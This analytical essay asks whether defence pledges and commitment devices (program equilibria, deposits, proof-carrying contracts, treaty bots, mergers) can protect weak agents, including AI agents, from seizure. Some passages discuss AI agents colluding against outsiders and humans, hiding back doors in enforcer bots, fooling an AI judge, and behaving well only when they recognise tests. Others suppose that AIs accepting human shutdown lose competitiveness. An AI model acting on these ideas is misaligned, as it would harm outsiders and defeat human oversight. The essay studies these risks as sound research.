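Much of this concentration didn't require anyone to break the law. Among the four agents, A could also become dominant without seizing anything. If A bought everything that gives D its power, A would have a power of 71, and B and C together would have 70. A rule that protected every owner would then also protect what A had bought.

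## Can a large group that pledges in advance to defend the weak deter seizure?

D is safe from a joint attack by A and B only if one of them declines to take part, and a defence pledge could give B a reason to decline. To join A, B would have to break its promise to defend D, and it might fear what the others would do about that later. (Agents may have technical ways to make a pledge binding, but here it is only a promise.)

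### How much power does a pledge need?

Suppose all four agents sign the pledge and A attacks D anyway. If B and C keep their word, A has 50 against the others' 91 and the attack fails. If A and B both break the pledge, C and D have 51 against 90 and lose. If B and C break it instead, A and D beat them 71 to 70.

Let T be the total power and K the combined power of the agents who keep the pledge. When the greater power wins, no coalition of the others can win if K is more than half of T. If K is less than half, the others can act together to rob the agents who keep the pledge. In the four-agent example, K must exceed 70.5. A and any one partner have that much, and so do B, C and D, but only if all three keep the pledge.

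Whether a pledge deters seizure depends on which agents would keep it, not on who signed it. A pledge signed by all four agents fails if A and B break it, but one that only A and D would keep still barely works.

Half of the total power may not be enough if help comes late or incomplete. If only a fraction s of the promised power arrives, K has to exceed T/(1 + s). When s is 0.8, that threshold is about 78, which A and C together still meet but A and D no longer do. When s is 0.5, the threshold rises to 94. Even B, C and D together then fall short, so the pledge works only if A and two others keep it.

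If defenders have an advantage, the group needs less power to deter seizure. When attackers need more than 60 percent of the power to win, agents with 40 percent can protect themselves, and B and C could do so without A. But in the expulsion game, the same advantage let A and B trust each other, because A could no longer turn on B afterward.

### A group strong enough to defend everyone can rob everyone

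A coalition with more than half the power can also take whatever outsiders own. If B, C and D pledge to defend only one another, they form the same trio that expels A in the expulsion game. To support a rule of law, the pledge must therefore also protect outsiders and strong agents. Members must promise not to rob anyone and to resist any member who does.

The next table assumes the worst case for each victim, in which every agent that breaks the pledge joins the attack. The last column shows whose loyalty would be enough to save the victim.

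| Victim | Power of the other three | Enough to save the victim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | Any one of B, C and D |
| B | 101 | A alone, or C and D together |
| C | 111 | A alone, or B and D together |
| D | 120 | A alone, or B and C together |

A needs only one loyal neighbor, while each of the others needs either A or both of the remaining two, so A's pledge matters more than anyone else's. A also has a strong reason to want a pledge that covers strong agents, because it is the one that loses everything in the expulsion game. That may lead A to join the pledge, but it doesn't ensure that A will defend D.

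A fifth agent, E, with a power of 2, would be harder to protect because its help would change the outcome of only very close fights. Hadfield and Weingast note that in their model, the law has to serve only the agents whose help makes enforcement effective. The others would defend E if they treated abandoning it as a breach like any other, one that put the whole pledge in doubt. But if they share an understanding that the pledge doesn't cover E, they can let A rob it without worrying about their own property.

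### Leaving the fighting to others

When A attacks D alone, either B or C can save D by joining it, with a combined 61 or 51 against A's 50. Suppose a successful robbery would leave B and C each 5 worse off through later insecurity, and each defender loses 2 by fighting. B and C both want D defended, but each would rather the other did it.

Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each stays home with a probability of 0.4. Neither can do better by changing its plan, because an agent that joins always loses 2, and one that stays home loses 5 with a probability of 0.4, an average of 2. So D loses its property 16 percent of the time, when both stay home. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. It gets worse with more potential volunteers. If any one of ten agents could save D, nobody would come 36 percent of the time.

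The pledge could name the agent that has to act first, but then A would know in advance whom to bribe. Alternatively, D could pay for help, since it would be willing to give up a little more than 2 to save property worth 20.

Often a defence needs contributions from many members, again and again. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, analyze this case with a model they borrow from Bendor and Mookherjee. In each period, every one of n members either contributes, at a cost of 1, or shirks. Each contribution produces a benefit of b, which all the members share equally. Because b is more than 1 but less than n, contributions benefit the group as a whole, but a shirker saves more than it loses. Everyone contributes until somebody shirks, and after that nobody contributes again. If d is the discount factor, contributing is worthwhile when

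d ≥ (n − b) / (b(n − 1))

With b at 1.5, d has to be at least 0.5 for three members, 0.6 for six and 0.65 for 21. De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. But in their formula the required d never rises above 1/b, which is about 0.67 here. Sufficiently patient agents could therefore keep up a pledge in a group of any size, provided everyone can see who shirked and believes that a single failure would end the pledge for good. I expect few members of a group of a thousand would believe that.

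In the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, the thirteen American states pledged to assist one another against attack. Congress could ask the states for money and troops but couldn't compel them to send any, and they often sent much less than it asked for.

The usual remedy is a central authority with the power to police its members. De Figueiredo and Weingast point out that such an authority has its own interests, and that the resources it needs for defence also make it harder for members to resist when it preys on them.

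The four agents would face this problem almost immediately. Suppose each hands 22 percent of its power to a new agent, the center. The center then has 31.0, A has 39.0, B has 31.2, C has 23.4 and D has 16.4. If A and B attack, the center, C and D can stop them, with a combined power of 70.8 against 70.2. No two agents can now defeat the rest, even if the center is one of them.

But B, C and D can still rob A, since together they have 71.0 and A and the center have 70.0. If the four hand over 23 percent instead, A and the center have 70.9 and the other three have 70.1, so the center can protect A. The same advantage would also let the center and A rob the other three.

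### Doubt about whether the others will come

Say A's power grows from 50 to 65. Neither B nor C can now save D alone, because B and D together have 61 and C and D have 51. All three together have 91 and can still win. A defender that stays out now loses 5 and saves only 2, so it no longer gains by free riding. But B doesn't know whether C will join the defense.

B and C each lose 2 if both join the defence and 5 if both stay home. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither agent would do better by changing its choice alone. An agent that joined alone would still lose the 5 and would also bear the losses from fighting. B should join if it thinks the probability that C will join is at least 0.4, or at least 0.8 if A would also take 10 from any defender it defeats. B and C could therefore both want to defend D, and truthfully say so, yet stay home because each doubts that the other will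 join.

Weingast (2005) sees this coordination problem in the policing of political officials. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* reduces it to one sovereign and two citizens, who are in much the same position as A, B and C.

The obvious remedy is to make the pledge public. Everyone has to know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast think this requirement means the pledge can't be very vague about what counts as a seizure. B may be fairly sure that an act counts as one, but it also has to be sure that C agrees, and that C expects B to agree, and each step adds some doubt.

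Public rules may also make attackers doubt one another. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) argues that widely known human rights laws can coordinate what administrators expect of one another when a government asks them to carry out abuses. An administrator who expects colleagues to refuse has more reason to refuse too. In the same way, B might turn down A's invitation to rob D and C if it suspects that A's other partners will stay away. This matters little when only A and B are in the plot, because B can see that A is taking part, but it would matter more in a plot that needed twenty participants.

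Publicity doesn't help if everyone publicly expects the pledge to fail. Gowder points out that collective enforcement needs some trust before there is any record to rely on. People have reason to extend that trust only if they think the law serves the others too. He therefore expects law to have a better chance of getting started if it visibly takes everyone's interests into account. By this reasoning, if the pledge left D out, C would also have some reason to doubt it.

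A larger group is more reliable only if each member is more likely than not to keep the pledge. Suppose that all agents have equal power, that each independently keeps the pledge with a probability of 0.6, and that those who break it join the attackers. The defenders then have a majority 63 percent of the time with ten agents and 97 percent of the time with a hundred. If the probability is only 0.4, increasing the group from ten agents to a hundred lowers the chance of a defending majority from 17 percent to about 2 percent.

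These figures assume that the agents decide independently, which they probably wouldn't. If the rest of the hundred copy the first few to respond, the group is about as reliable as those few. AI agents built on the same model might also make the same mistake at the same time, even if they had separate goals.

### Buying off a defender

A robber can try to split the group instead of waiting for doubt to weaken it. A could threaten both C and D, then offer to spare C if C abandons D. Or it could offer B part of what it takes. With A at its usual power of 50, keeping B neutral isn't enough, because C and D can still hold A off with a margin of one. So A has to get both B and C to stay out, or persuade one of them to fight on its side.

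Suppose D's property is worth 20 to A, and A would lose 5 to later insecurity if it robbed D. A can then offer a partner up to 15. B would also lose 5 by joining, so it should accept anything much above 5. The pledge can prevent this only if B and C would each lose more than 15 by joining the attack, because A needs only one of them and will approach whichever would accept less.

Members could agree to treat a bribe as part of the robbery and take it back. That would raise the price of bribery, but only for bribes they can detect. A could pay B with a favorable contract a year later, and C would struggle to prove that the contract was a bribe.

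Gowder put this kind of bribery into a computer simulation of legal order. An elite of 100 faces 1,000 ordinary citizens, who are divided into two to five groups. In each round, the elite can leave the law in place, take everything for itself, or bribe some groups and take the rest. Each citizen then decides whether to resist, based on the bribe, personal commitment to the law, and how many others seem likely to resist. The probability that a revolt succeeds equals the resisters' share of all power. Random shocks move power between groups before the next round.

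Gowder ran the simulation 201,000 times with different starting conditions, and the legal order lasted all 1,000 rounds in 88.5 percent of the runs. Unequal power among the groups of citizens was the most reliable predictor of failure. He attributes this to the elite being able to buy one very powerful group more cheaply than many weaker ones.

This is some evidence that a pledge among equals would hold up better than one among A, B, C and D. I wouldn't rely on the 88.5 percent, because Gowder says that only the direction of each effect is clearly meaningful. The sizes depend on how he wrote the equations. The players also consider only the current round, so nobody resists for fear of being the next target. Trust among citizens had only a weak and ambiguous effect, which he can't fully explain. If pledges depend on mutual confidence, trust should have mattered a good deal.

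### Seizures too small to fight over

B loses 5 if A takes all 20 units of D's property. If B's loss is proportional, B loses 0.25 for each unit A takes. B would lose 2 by fighting, so it will fight only over seizures of 8 or more. A can therefore take 7 units, then 7 more, then the last 6, without ever giving B a reason to fight. Schelling discussed this method as "salami tactics".

Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938, took the Sudetenland that autumn and occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Britain and France did not go to war over any of these steps, partly because each was easier to tolerate than the whole series would have been. Their leaders had other reasons too, including unready armed forces.

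One remedy is to add up everything A has taken and demand all of it back. If A has already taken 7 and takes one more, it is worth it to B to fight to recover all 8. A would then stop at 7, which leaves D with 13. The count can't start again each year, or A will wait for the reset. It also has to cover all robbers together. Otherwise A and B could each take 7 and stay below the limit.

A pledge with a range of penalties is more credible against small seizures than one that allows only war or nothing. For example, if B loses only 0.1 by refusing to trade with A for a while, B can respond to a seizure of 0.4. But penalties that hurt B little may not hurt A much either, especially if A has little need for trade.

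### When both sides claim to be the victim

Suppose A and B clash over a server, and each says the other attacked first. C believes A, and D believes B. If C and D both keep their pledge as they understand it, A and C fight B and D, 80 against 61. The pledge would then have turned a fight between two agents into a fight among all four.

An agreed judge could settle who was in the right, as in the model with two buyers and a seller. Gowder says the judge needn't be a court, because people need only a signal that they all receive and follow. A newspaper editor would do if the public trusted the editor and people expected one another to act on the editor's word.

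Another approach is to judge whether a state followed an agreed procedure before going to war, which is much easier than judging who owns a disputed border. In the Covenant of the League of Nations, members promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the decision before going to war. A state that went to war without taking these steps had broken the Covenant, even if its original complaint was fair.

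Procedures take time, though, and the party in possession benefits from delay. The members could require everyone to restore the situation that existed before the clash while the judge decides. That protects D against a sudden seizure, but it would equally protect A if A had quietly taken the server a year earlier and D was now trying to get it back.

The 1215 version of Magna Carta contained a procedure like this. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* says that economists' conditions for a self-enforcing constitution include clear public limits on the ruler and a bargain that benefits both sides. Under the charter, 25 barons were to watch over King John. If four of them notified him of a breach and he didn't correct it within 40 days, the barons could seize his castles and lands until he did. The procedure specified when the barons could act, but it couldn't make John expect to lose. He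 had the pope annul the charter within about ten weeks, and the two sides were soon at war.

### When one member keeps growing

Even if A never robs anyone, its growth can change who is needed to defend D. While A's power is below 51, either B or C can save D alone. Between 51 and 61, only B can. Between 61 and 91, B and C must act together, so the defence fails if either stays out. Above 91, A is dominant and the pledge is useless.

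In *Constitution or Conflict?*, Grossman (2002) reaches a similar conclusion about constitutions. One of the conditions he lists for designing a self-enforcing constitution is that no party to a dispute has a big advantage in civil conflict.

The others might attack A before it becomes dominant. At a power of 80, A would still lose to B, C and D, whose combined power is 91. But A has broken no rule, and a pledge that allows members to seize the property of anyone who grows too fast doesn't protect property. Such a pledge would also give A a reason to strike first or hide its growth. A cap on power that everyone accepts in advance would be better, because A would know what to expect. The members would still need a way to measure power, and A might pass the cap between measurements.

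Recruiting new members is less provocative. If A's power reaches 95, then B, C and D could restore the balance by admitting an agent with a power of 10. The nobles in Gowder's example do this when they recruit the middle class. In the expulsion game, adding a member failed because the old members could expel the new one. Here, they have a reason to keep the new member while A remains a threat.

I'm not sure how long any such arrangement would last. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of only sixteen years. Constitutions fail for many reasons unrelated to defence pledges, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But the drafters wanted these constitutions to last, and most of the constitutions had armies, courts and tax collectors to support them.

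### Should members who stay home lose their protection?

Members could agree that whoever fails to help in a defence loses the pledge's protection. Say A attacks D, B doesn't help, and C and D hold A off by 51 to 50. Under this rule, anyone may now take B's property.

The threat against B is credible. A, C and D have 101 against B's 40, and they would gain from the attack rather than give something up to help others. If what they take doesn't add to their power, they also have no reason to fear each other afterward, because A's 50 is still less than C and D's combined 51. If it does, C and D will want to fix the shares before they join, because with more than 20.5 of B's 40, A would have more than half of the total and could overpower them both.

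If B expects all this, it will come to D's defence. Staying home saves it 2 and costs it everything.

The rule is much weaker when several members default at once. Suppose C attacks D, and neither A nor B defends D. Punishing A and B would take more power than their combined 90, but C and D together have only 51. So the rule can't create a loyal majority, but it can hold a group together when loyal members already have more than half the power, the same threshold as before.

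The rule also rewards false accusations. A, C and D can rob B whenever they agree to, and the rule gives them a respectable excuse. They can easily accuse B of failing to help, even if it was on its way when the fighting ended or never got the call. A and D could also stage an attack when B couldn't respond, then divide B's property. The richer B is, the more the others gain from finding it guilty.

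A fine would be safer than outlawry. If a member that stays home owes 4, twice what it saved, it has enough reason to come, and its accusers have much less to gain. The fine could go to the victim of the original attack or into a fund that no accuser controls, but then A, C and D get nothing for collecting it and may not bother. B will probably pay if it expects all three to insist, since its 40 can't beat their combined 101, so payment again depends on what the members expect of each other. I still think a fine is the better rule, because failing to collect one does less damage than dividing up an innocent member's property.

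Punishing defaulters raises a deeper difficulty, because punishment can also sustain seizure. De Figueiredo and Weingast cite the folk theorems, a group of results in game theory showing that if players are patient enough, repeated interaction can sustain any feasible outcome in which each gets at least what it could secure alone. Since D can secure very little alone, the possible equilibria include both a general pledge and an arrangement in which A, B and C share D's income and punish anyone who helps D.

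The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped someone escape from slavery with a fine of up to 1,000 dollars and up to six months in prison. Punishments like these can make reluctant people enforce a rule, whatever the rule is. Members of a pledge would therefore need to settle on protecting everyone as their focal point before they set up strong punishments for disloyalty.

### Collective security among states

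States have tried defence pledges, called collective security, in which each member promises to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. States resemble the four agents more than citizens do, because they have no government above them, differ greatly in power and can form coalitions.

Much of the formal theory concerns a different arrangement, the balance of power. *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, analyzes states that compare their total resources much as the four agents do. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. Essential states can survive, but others may not. D is essential with a power of 21, because A needs it to beat B and C, but not with a power of 19.

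A threatened state in their theory can also protect itself by giving another state enough resources to hold exactly half of the total. D could do this by giving A 20.5. The others then couldn't defeat A and wouldn't want to help it grow further. D would survive as an agent, but it would have only 0.5 left, having given up nearly all of its property.

Niou and Ordeshook later treated the balance of power and collective security as different equilibria of the same kind of game. States leave each other alone under the balance of power because of the coalitions that might form, whereas under collective security they do so because they expect everyone to punish an aggressor. This supports the idea that a pledge can hold among self-interested parties, but those parties could instead end up with the balance of power, under which a very weak state may disappear.

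Critics doubt that states would rely on such a promise. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argues that states often can't agree on who the aggressor is, that they are reluctant to fight their friends, that each will try to leave the burden to others, and that collective security turns local wars into wider ones. His objections closely match the problems of the four agents. The objections are weaker for agents that can observe attacks well and have no old friendships, though AI agents may well have allies of their own.

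Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 showed several of these problems together. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations. A clash at the oasis of Walwal had started the dispute ten months earlier, and arbitrators took until September to report that neither side was to blame. The League named Italy the aggressor within days of the invasion. Members then restricted trade with Italy, but they exempted oil and kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Britain and France, by far the most important members able to act, both hoped for Italy's help against Germany. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that summer.

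The members agreed on the facts and had more than enough power to stop Italy. The pledge failed because Britain and France thought a friendly Italy was worth more to them than Ethiopia's independence. In terms of the four-agent example, A didn't have to give B anything to stay neutral, because B already expected to need A's help against another agent.

The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 went much better. The United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion on the same day and imposed a trade embargo within the week. In November it authorized force if Iraq didn't leave by 15 January 1991. A coalition of more than thirty countries drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February. Nobody seriously doubted who had attacked. Iraq had tried to take a whole country at once, so nobody could dismiss the seizure as small. Free riding was a smaller problem than usual, because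 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Germany and others paid most of the American costs.

Even so, Kuwait is only a partial success for collective security. Iraq had signed the United Nations Charter and invaded anyway, so the general promise didn't deter it. Kuwait regained its territory only after seven months of occupation and looting. The United States, which supplied most of the force, was far stronger than Iraq and had its own interest in the region's oil. It also had the vote of the Soviet Union, which might once have protected Iraq. That resembles A defending D against C, the easiest case for any pledge. The Charter offers less protection in D's worst case, an attack by A with a partner, because the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against themselves.

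## Can AI agents make such pledges binding?

B may sincerely promise to defend D and still change its mind when A attacks. People use contracts and deposits to make promises harder to break. Software agents may have stronger methods, because others can read a program, test it and sometimes prove what it will do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option. A fine is a soft device, and burning your own boats before a battle is a hard one.

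### Programs that read one another's code

A program that acts for its owner can make its action depend on the code of the programs it faces. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what this does to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Say each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player that simply picks a move does better to defect. But suppose each player submits a program instead, and both submit this one:

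```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

The two programs match, so both players get 3. A player that submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects. Since neither player gains by switching, Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

Defenders may hold back because they doubt that others will fight, and the same trick removes that doubt. If A's power has grown to 65, B and C can save D only by acting together. Each could put its forces under a program that fights only if the other's program is identical. Neither would then have to fight without the other, and A couldn't bribe either of them once the programs controlled their forces.

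Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Each player submits a program that plays its part in an agreed outcome and punishes any player whose program differs. This allows the same range of outcomes as the folk theorems, from a general defence pledge to an arrangement in which the other three live off D, but does not require repeated play.

The proof considers only one deviator at a time. In Tennenholtz's version, the program checks the players in a fixed order and punishes the first whose code differs. If A and B both deviated, C and D would punish only A. Better code wouldn't help much, since C and D would still be too weak.

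Cooperating only with programs that have identical code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with this rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Later programs look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though the reasoning looks circular, since each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

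The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate would be true. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true," it can prove the statement itself.

Another kind of program simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that sometimes cooperates without simulating. If it does so 5 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. But a defence pledge may have many members. With three players, each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and their number can grow without limit. The programs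 can avoid this by using the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point.

All these schemes require each agent to see the code that the others will actually run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the schemes have problems if others can't inspect all the code, or if someone can change it after the inspection. The code must also control all of the agent's forces. If B shows C a program that controls only 20 of B's 40 units of power, B can still use the other 20 however it likes.

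An agent that reads another's code also has to understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent judging three other programs would get all three right only 68 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. Newer models probably do better, but these programs came from a public library, whereas an agent planning a robbery could write code meant to mislead.

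### Can one agent look inside another?

Today's most capable AI agents are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody set by hand rather than on a few lines of readable code. Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds anyway, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy.

Assadi doubts that AI agents can make such pledges binding, because he says neural networks are opaque even to themselves, more like brains than like formally verified software. He thinks sharing weights might have some value, though he isn't sure it gives AIs an advantage over humans, since people can scan brains too. But in his interview with Filan, he agrees that researchers already understand AI systems better than neuroscientists understand the brain. Filan adds that developers can record the data an AI learned from. So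 AIs may well be easier to inspect than people, but still not easy enough to guarantee that they will keep a pledge.

Partial inspection may sometimes be enough. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that observe only how similar they are to one another and cooperate on that basis. This could work for agents built on the same model. It would help D less if D's design differed from the others'.

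An agent could also test a possible partner by running copies of it. Assadi finds this clearly useful, and gives the example of simulating a potential business partner in a thousand scenarios to see if he would commit fraud. If a copy of B kept the pledge in a thousand tests, C could be about 95 percent confident that B would break it in fewer than 0.3 percent of such situations. But a real chance to rob D might differ from all the tests, and the copy might have behaved well only because it recognized them as tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that even agents that are reliable from day to day may face extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high.

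### Checking actions instead of minds

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to bind an agent without looking inside it. The parties write a contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract, whatever happens next. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Both parties can use remote attestation, in which the hardware certifies the software, to confirm which software the Airlock is running.

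In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and the contract allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating. The agent therefore can't produce a valid proof, and the booking fails even if nobody detects the agent's motive.

This helps weak parties because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A would have to do the difficult reasoning, while D would need only a small, trustworthy checker. The parties must still trust the Airlock's software and its description of the world, and their contract must match what they intend.

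The larger problem is that the Airlock must be the agent's only way to act on whatever the contract protects. A travel agent can work under that condition. But to meet it, A would have to put all its forces behind the Airlock, and D would have to know that A had kept none back. The method also suits prohibitions better than duties. It can block B from attacking D, but if B does nothing when A attacks, there is no action to block. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract, so a pledge among many agents would go beyond their work.

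### Deposits that robbers would forfeit

A deposit could give B a reason to act. Each agent places some property in escrow with a third party, and an agent that breaks the pledge loses its deposit. It is enough that others can establish a breach after it happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that people can verify after the fact.

Suppose A and B could take 20 from D, and each would lose 5 to later insecurity. Together they would gain 10. If each also forfeited a deposit of more than 5, the robbery would leave them worse off. If only B had made a deposit, it would have to be more than 10, because A could offer B up to 15 of the 20, and B would still gain 10 after losing 5 to insecurity. Deposits have to grow with the amount that robbers could take, so protecting a rich agent could tie up a great deal of property.

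Deposits have an advantage over reputation because an agent wouldn't recover a lost deposit by taking a new identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a record of past conduct deters only agents with persistent identities, since others can return under new ones. Agents could also use cryptography to show that they have enough funds without revealing how much they own.

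But someone has to hold the deposits. If C holds them, A and B can defeat C and D and take their own deposits back along with the loot. If the deposits are digital, the four agents could split the cryptographic key to them into four parts, any three of which would unlock them. A and B would have only two parts. They could threaten C to get a third, but C could destroy its part first.

Someone also has to decide whether a breach occurred. Smart contracts are programs on a shared ledger that transfer money when certain conditions hold. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says they don't work for agreements about the physical world without a reliable digital source of the relevant facts. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt as a judge, whose verdict counts as the truth. A and B would then have a reason to search in advance for evidence that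 would fool the model.

### Building an enforcer, or merging

The agents could instead build what Assadi calls a treaty bot, a new AI that enforces their agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar arrangement in which two AIs oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. Unlike an ordinary central authority, a successful treaty bot would have no goals beyond what the treaty required.

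Assadi warns that one party might hide a flaw or a back door in the bot while helping to build it, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design the bot or inspect it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be among the less sophisticated and couldn't tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

These weaknesses matter more as the bot becomes more powerful. It needs more than half of the total power to beat any coalition without help. It would then be a dominant agent, and a back door would give A control over everyone's property, not just D's. With less power, it would need allies, and the members would again be unsure who would help.

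D could rely partly on others' inspections. C has as much reason as D to look for a back door that would let A rob everyone. But C doesn't have the same reason to report an instruction to ignore robberies of D, and might even have asked for that instruction.

Agents could also give up their separate goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai expects that AIs may merge by combining their utility functions, which measure numerically how much each agent values each outcome. For example, A and B could create a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utility functions. The successor would have no reason to take either founder's share, because its own goal would already balance both of theirs. Dai concludes that AIs with this ability won't need laws to keep peace among themselves, so Hanson's hope that the same laws would protect humans is probably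 futile.

For a merger to work, A and B must agree on how to weight their goals and be able to check that the successor has the combined goals. They must also hand over their power at the same time, since an agent that waited could keep its forces after the other had given up its own. Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so AIs under human control would be less competitive if merging is a big advantage.

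Assadi doesn't see the point of merging. Researchers can average the weights of two neural networks, but he knows of nobody who uses this in a product. This lack of use is weak evidence against Dai's proposal, because averaging weights isn't the same as combining goals, and A and B could build their successor from scratch. But a merger needs at least as much verification as a treaty bot, so Assadi's doubts about inspection apply to mergers too.

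### The same devices can bind robbers

These devices can bind agents to harmful promises as well as good ones. Without binding promises, fear of betrayal keeps B, C and D allied and stops A and B from joining forces. But if A can bind itself to leave B alone, A and B can take everything from C and D.

The following table compares the possible outcomes if the members of each group divide everything in proportion to their power:

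| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D, without binding promises | 0% | 44.0% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| A and B, with a binding pact | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% | 0% |
| A and D, with a binding pact | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 29.6% |
| All four, with a general pledge | 35.5% | 28.4% | 21.3% | 14.9% |

B gains only slightly by leaving the trio for A if A offers a proportional share. But A would otherwise lose everything, so it has reason to offer B more, perhaps half, and a binding promise lets it do so.

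A pact between A and D is better for both of them, but D must be able to check that A won't expel it later. If only the strongest agents have the skill to inspect one another, A and B can make a pact, but D can't make one with anybody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions the broader concern that cooperation between agents could harm outsiders, including humans who are less able to use the technology.

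Duclaux and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in prisoner's dilemma experiments with programs that had only partial information about each other. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation they could sustain. In these experiments, cooperation represents collusion among AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work, and the paper suggests controlling how much they can know about each other. Among the four agents, secrecy could keep A and B from colluding, but it would also prevent a verifiable pledge to protect D.

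Who can see the commitments may matter more. If A and B inspect each other in private, C and D may learn of the pact only when the attack begins. If everyone can see every commitment, C and D have a chance to make B a better offer before the pact becomes final.

Even a single agent can use commitment against D. Suppose A would lose 25 in fighting to take 20 from D. D can safely ignore an ordinary threat, because A would be worse off carrying it out. But if A puts its forces under a program that will attack unless D hands over 10, D does better to hand it over. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that the ability to make credible promises may also make threats credible, which helps extortion.

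### The rush to commit first

Before A makes the threat, D could protect itself by publicly binding itself never to pay. A would then gain nothing by binding itself to attack. But if A binds itself first and D still refuses to pay, the result is a fight that harms both. Each therefore wants to commit before the other.

Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents who care only about consequences tend to give in to commitments they already know about, so whoever commits first has great influence over the rest. Whether a commitment comes first depends on what the other agent has learned when it decides, not on clock time. The race also pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully. In one of his examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently, and end up in all-out war.

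In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover that the demands can't both be met.

A defence pledge can fail in the same way. Suppose B binds itself to defend whoever bought a disputed server, and C binds itself to defend whoever last held it. If A bought the server and D last held it, B must fight for A and C must fight for D, even if B and C would both now prefer to negotiate. Members should therefore agree on what counts as a seizure before they bind themselves to respond to one.

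Commitments can also depend on what others commit to. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents can bind themselves to some limits early and settle the rest after they have learned more. An agent can also refuse to receive news of the other's commitments, to show that an early demand won't influence it. If both do this, they can make incompatible commitments without knowing it. The model has only two agents at a time, so it doesn't cover coalitions.

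DiGiovanni's main proposal is to make failed bargaining less destructive. Agents could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. As long as they make the same demands as before, everyone gains by avoiding the destruction.

That condition is crucial for D. If A would lose 25 in a real fight but nothing in a simulated one, A would gain 20 from an attack it wouldn't otherwise have made. DiGiovanni recognizes that agents may demand more if they expect conflict to do them little harm, and considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. D should agree to simulated wars only if it can verify that A meets this requirement.

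### Which majority binds itself first?

A pledge and a predatory pact each need a majority of the total power, so they always share at least one member, and that member can't be bound both to defend D and to rob it. Once A and D, or B, C and D, have bound themselves to the pledge, no group of robbers can assemble a majority. But if A and B have bound themselves to rob the others first, C and D can't stop them by making promises to each other.

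The best time for a general pledge is therefore before any agents can make a narrow pact, or at least before they know who their partners would be. B gets 44.4 percent from a pact with A and 28.4 percent from a general pledge, so it prefers the pledge if it thinks there is more than about a 36 percent chance that A will choose another partner and leave B with nothing. Once A and B can bind each other and C and D can't, B has little reason to accept the smaller share from a general pledge.

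A pledge made early may have to rely on cruder devices, such as deposits and ordinary promises. These must then hold until the members can replace them with better ones, and A and B could use the change to drop D from the terms. A binding majority can also stop being a majority, as A and D would if D's power fell to 19.

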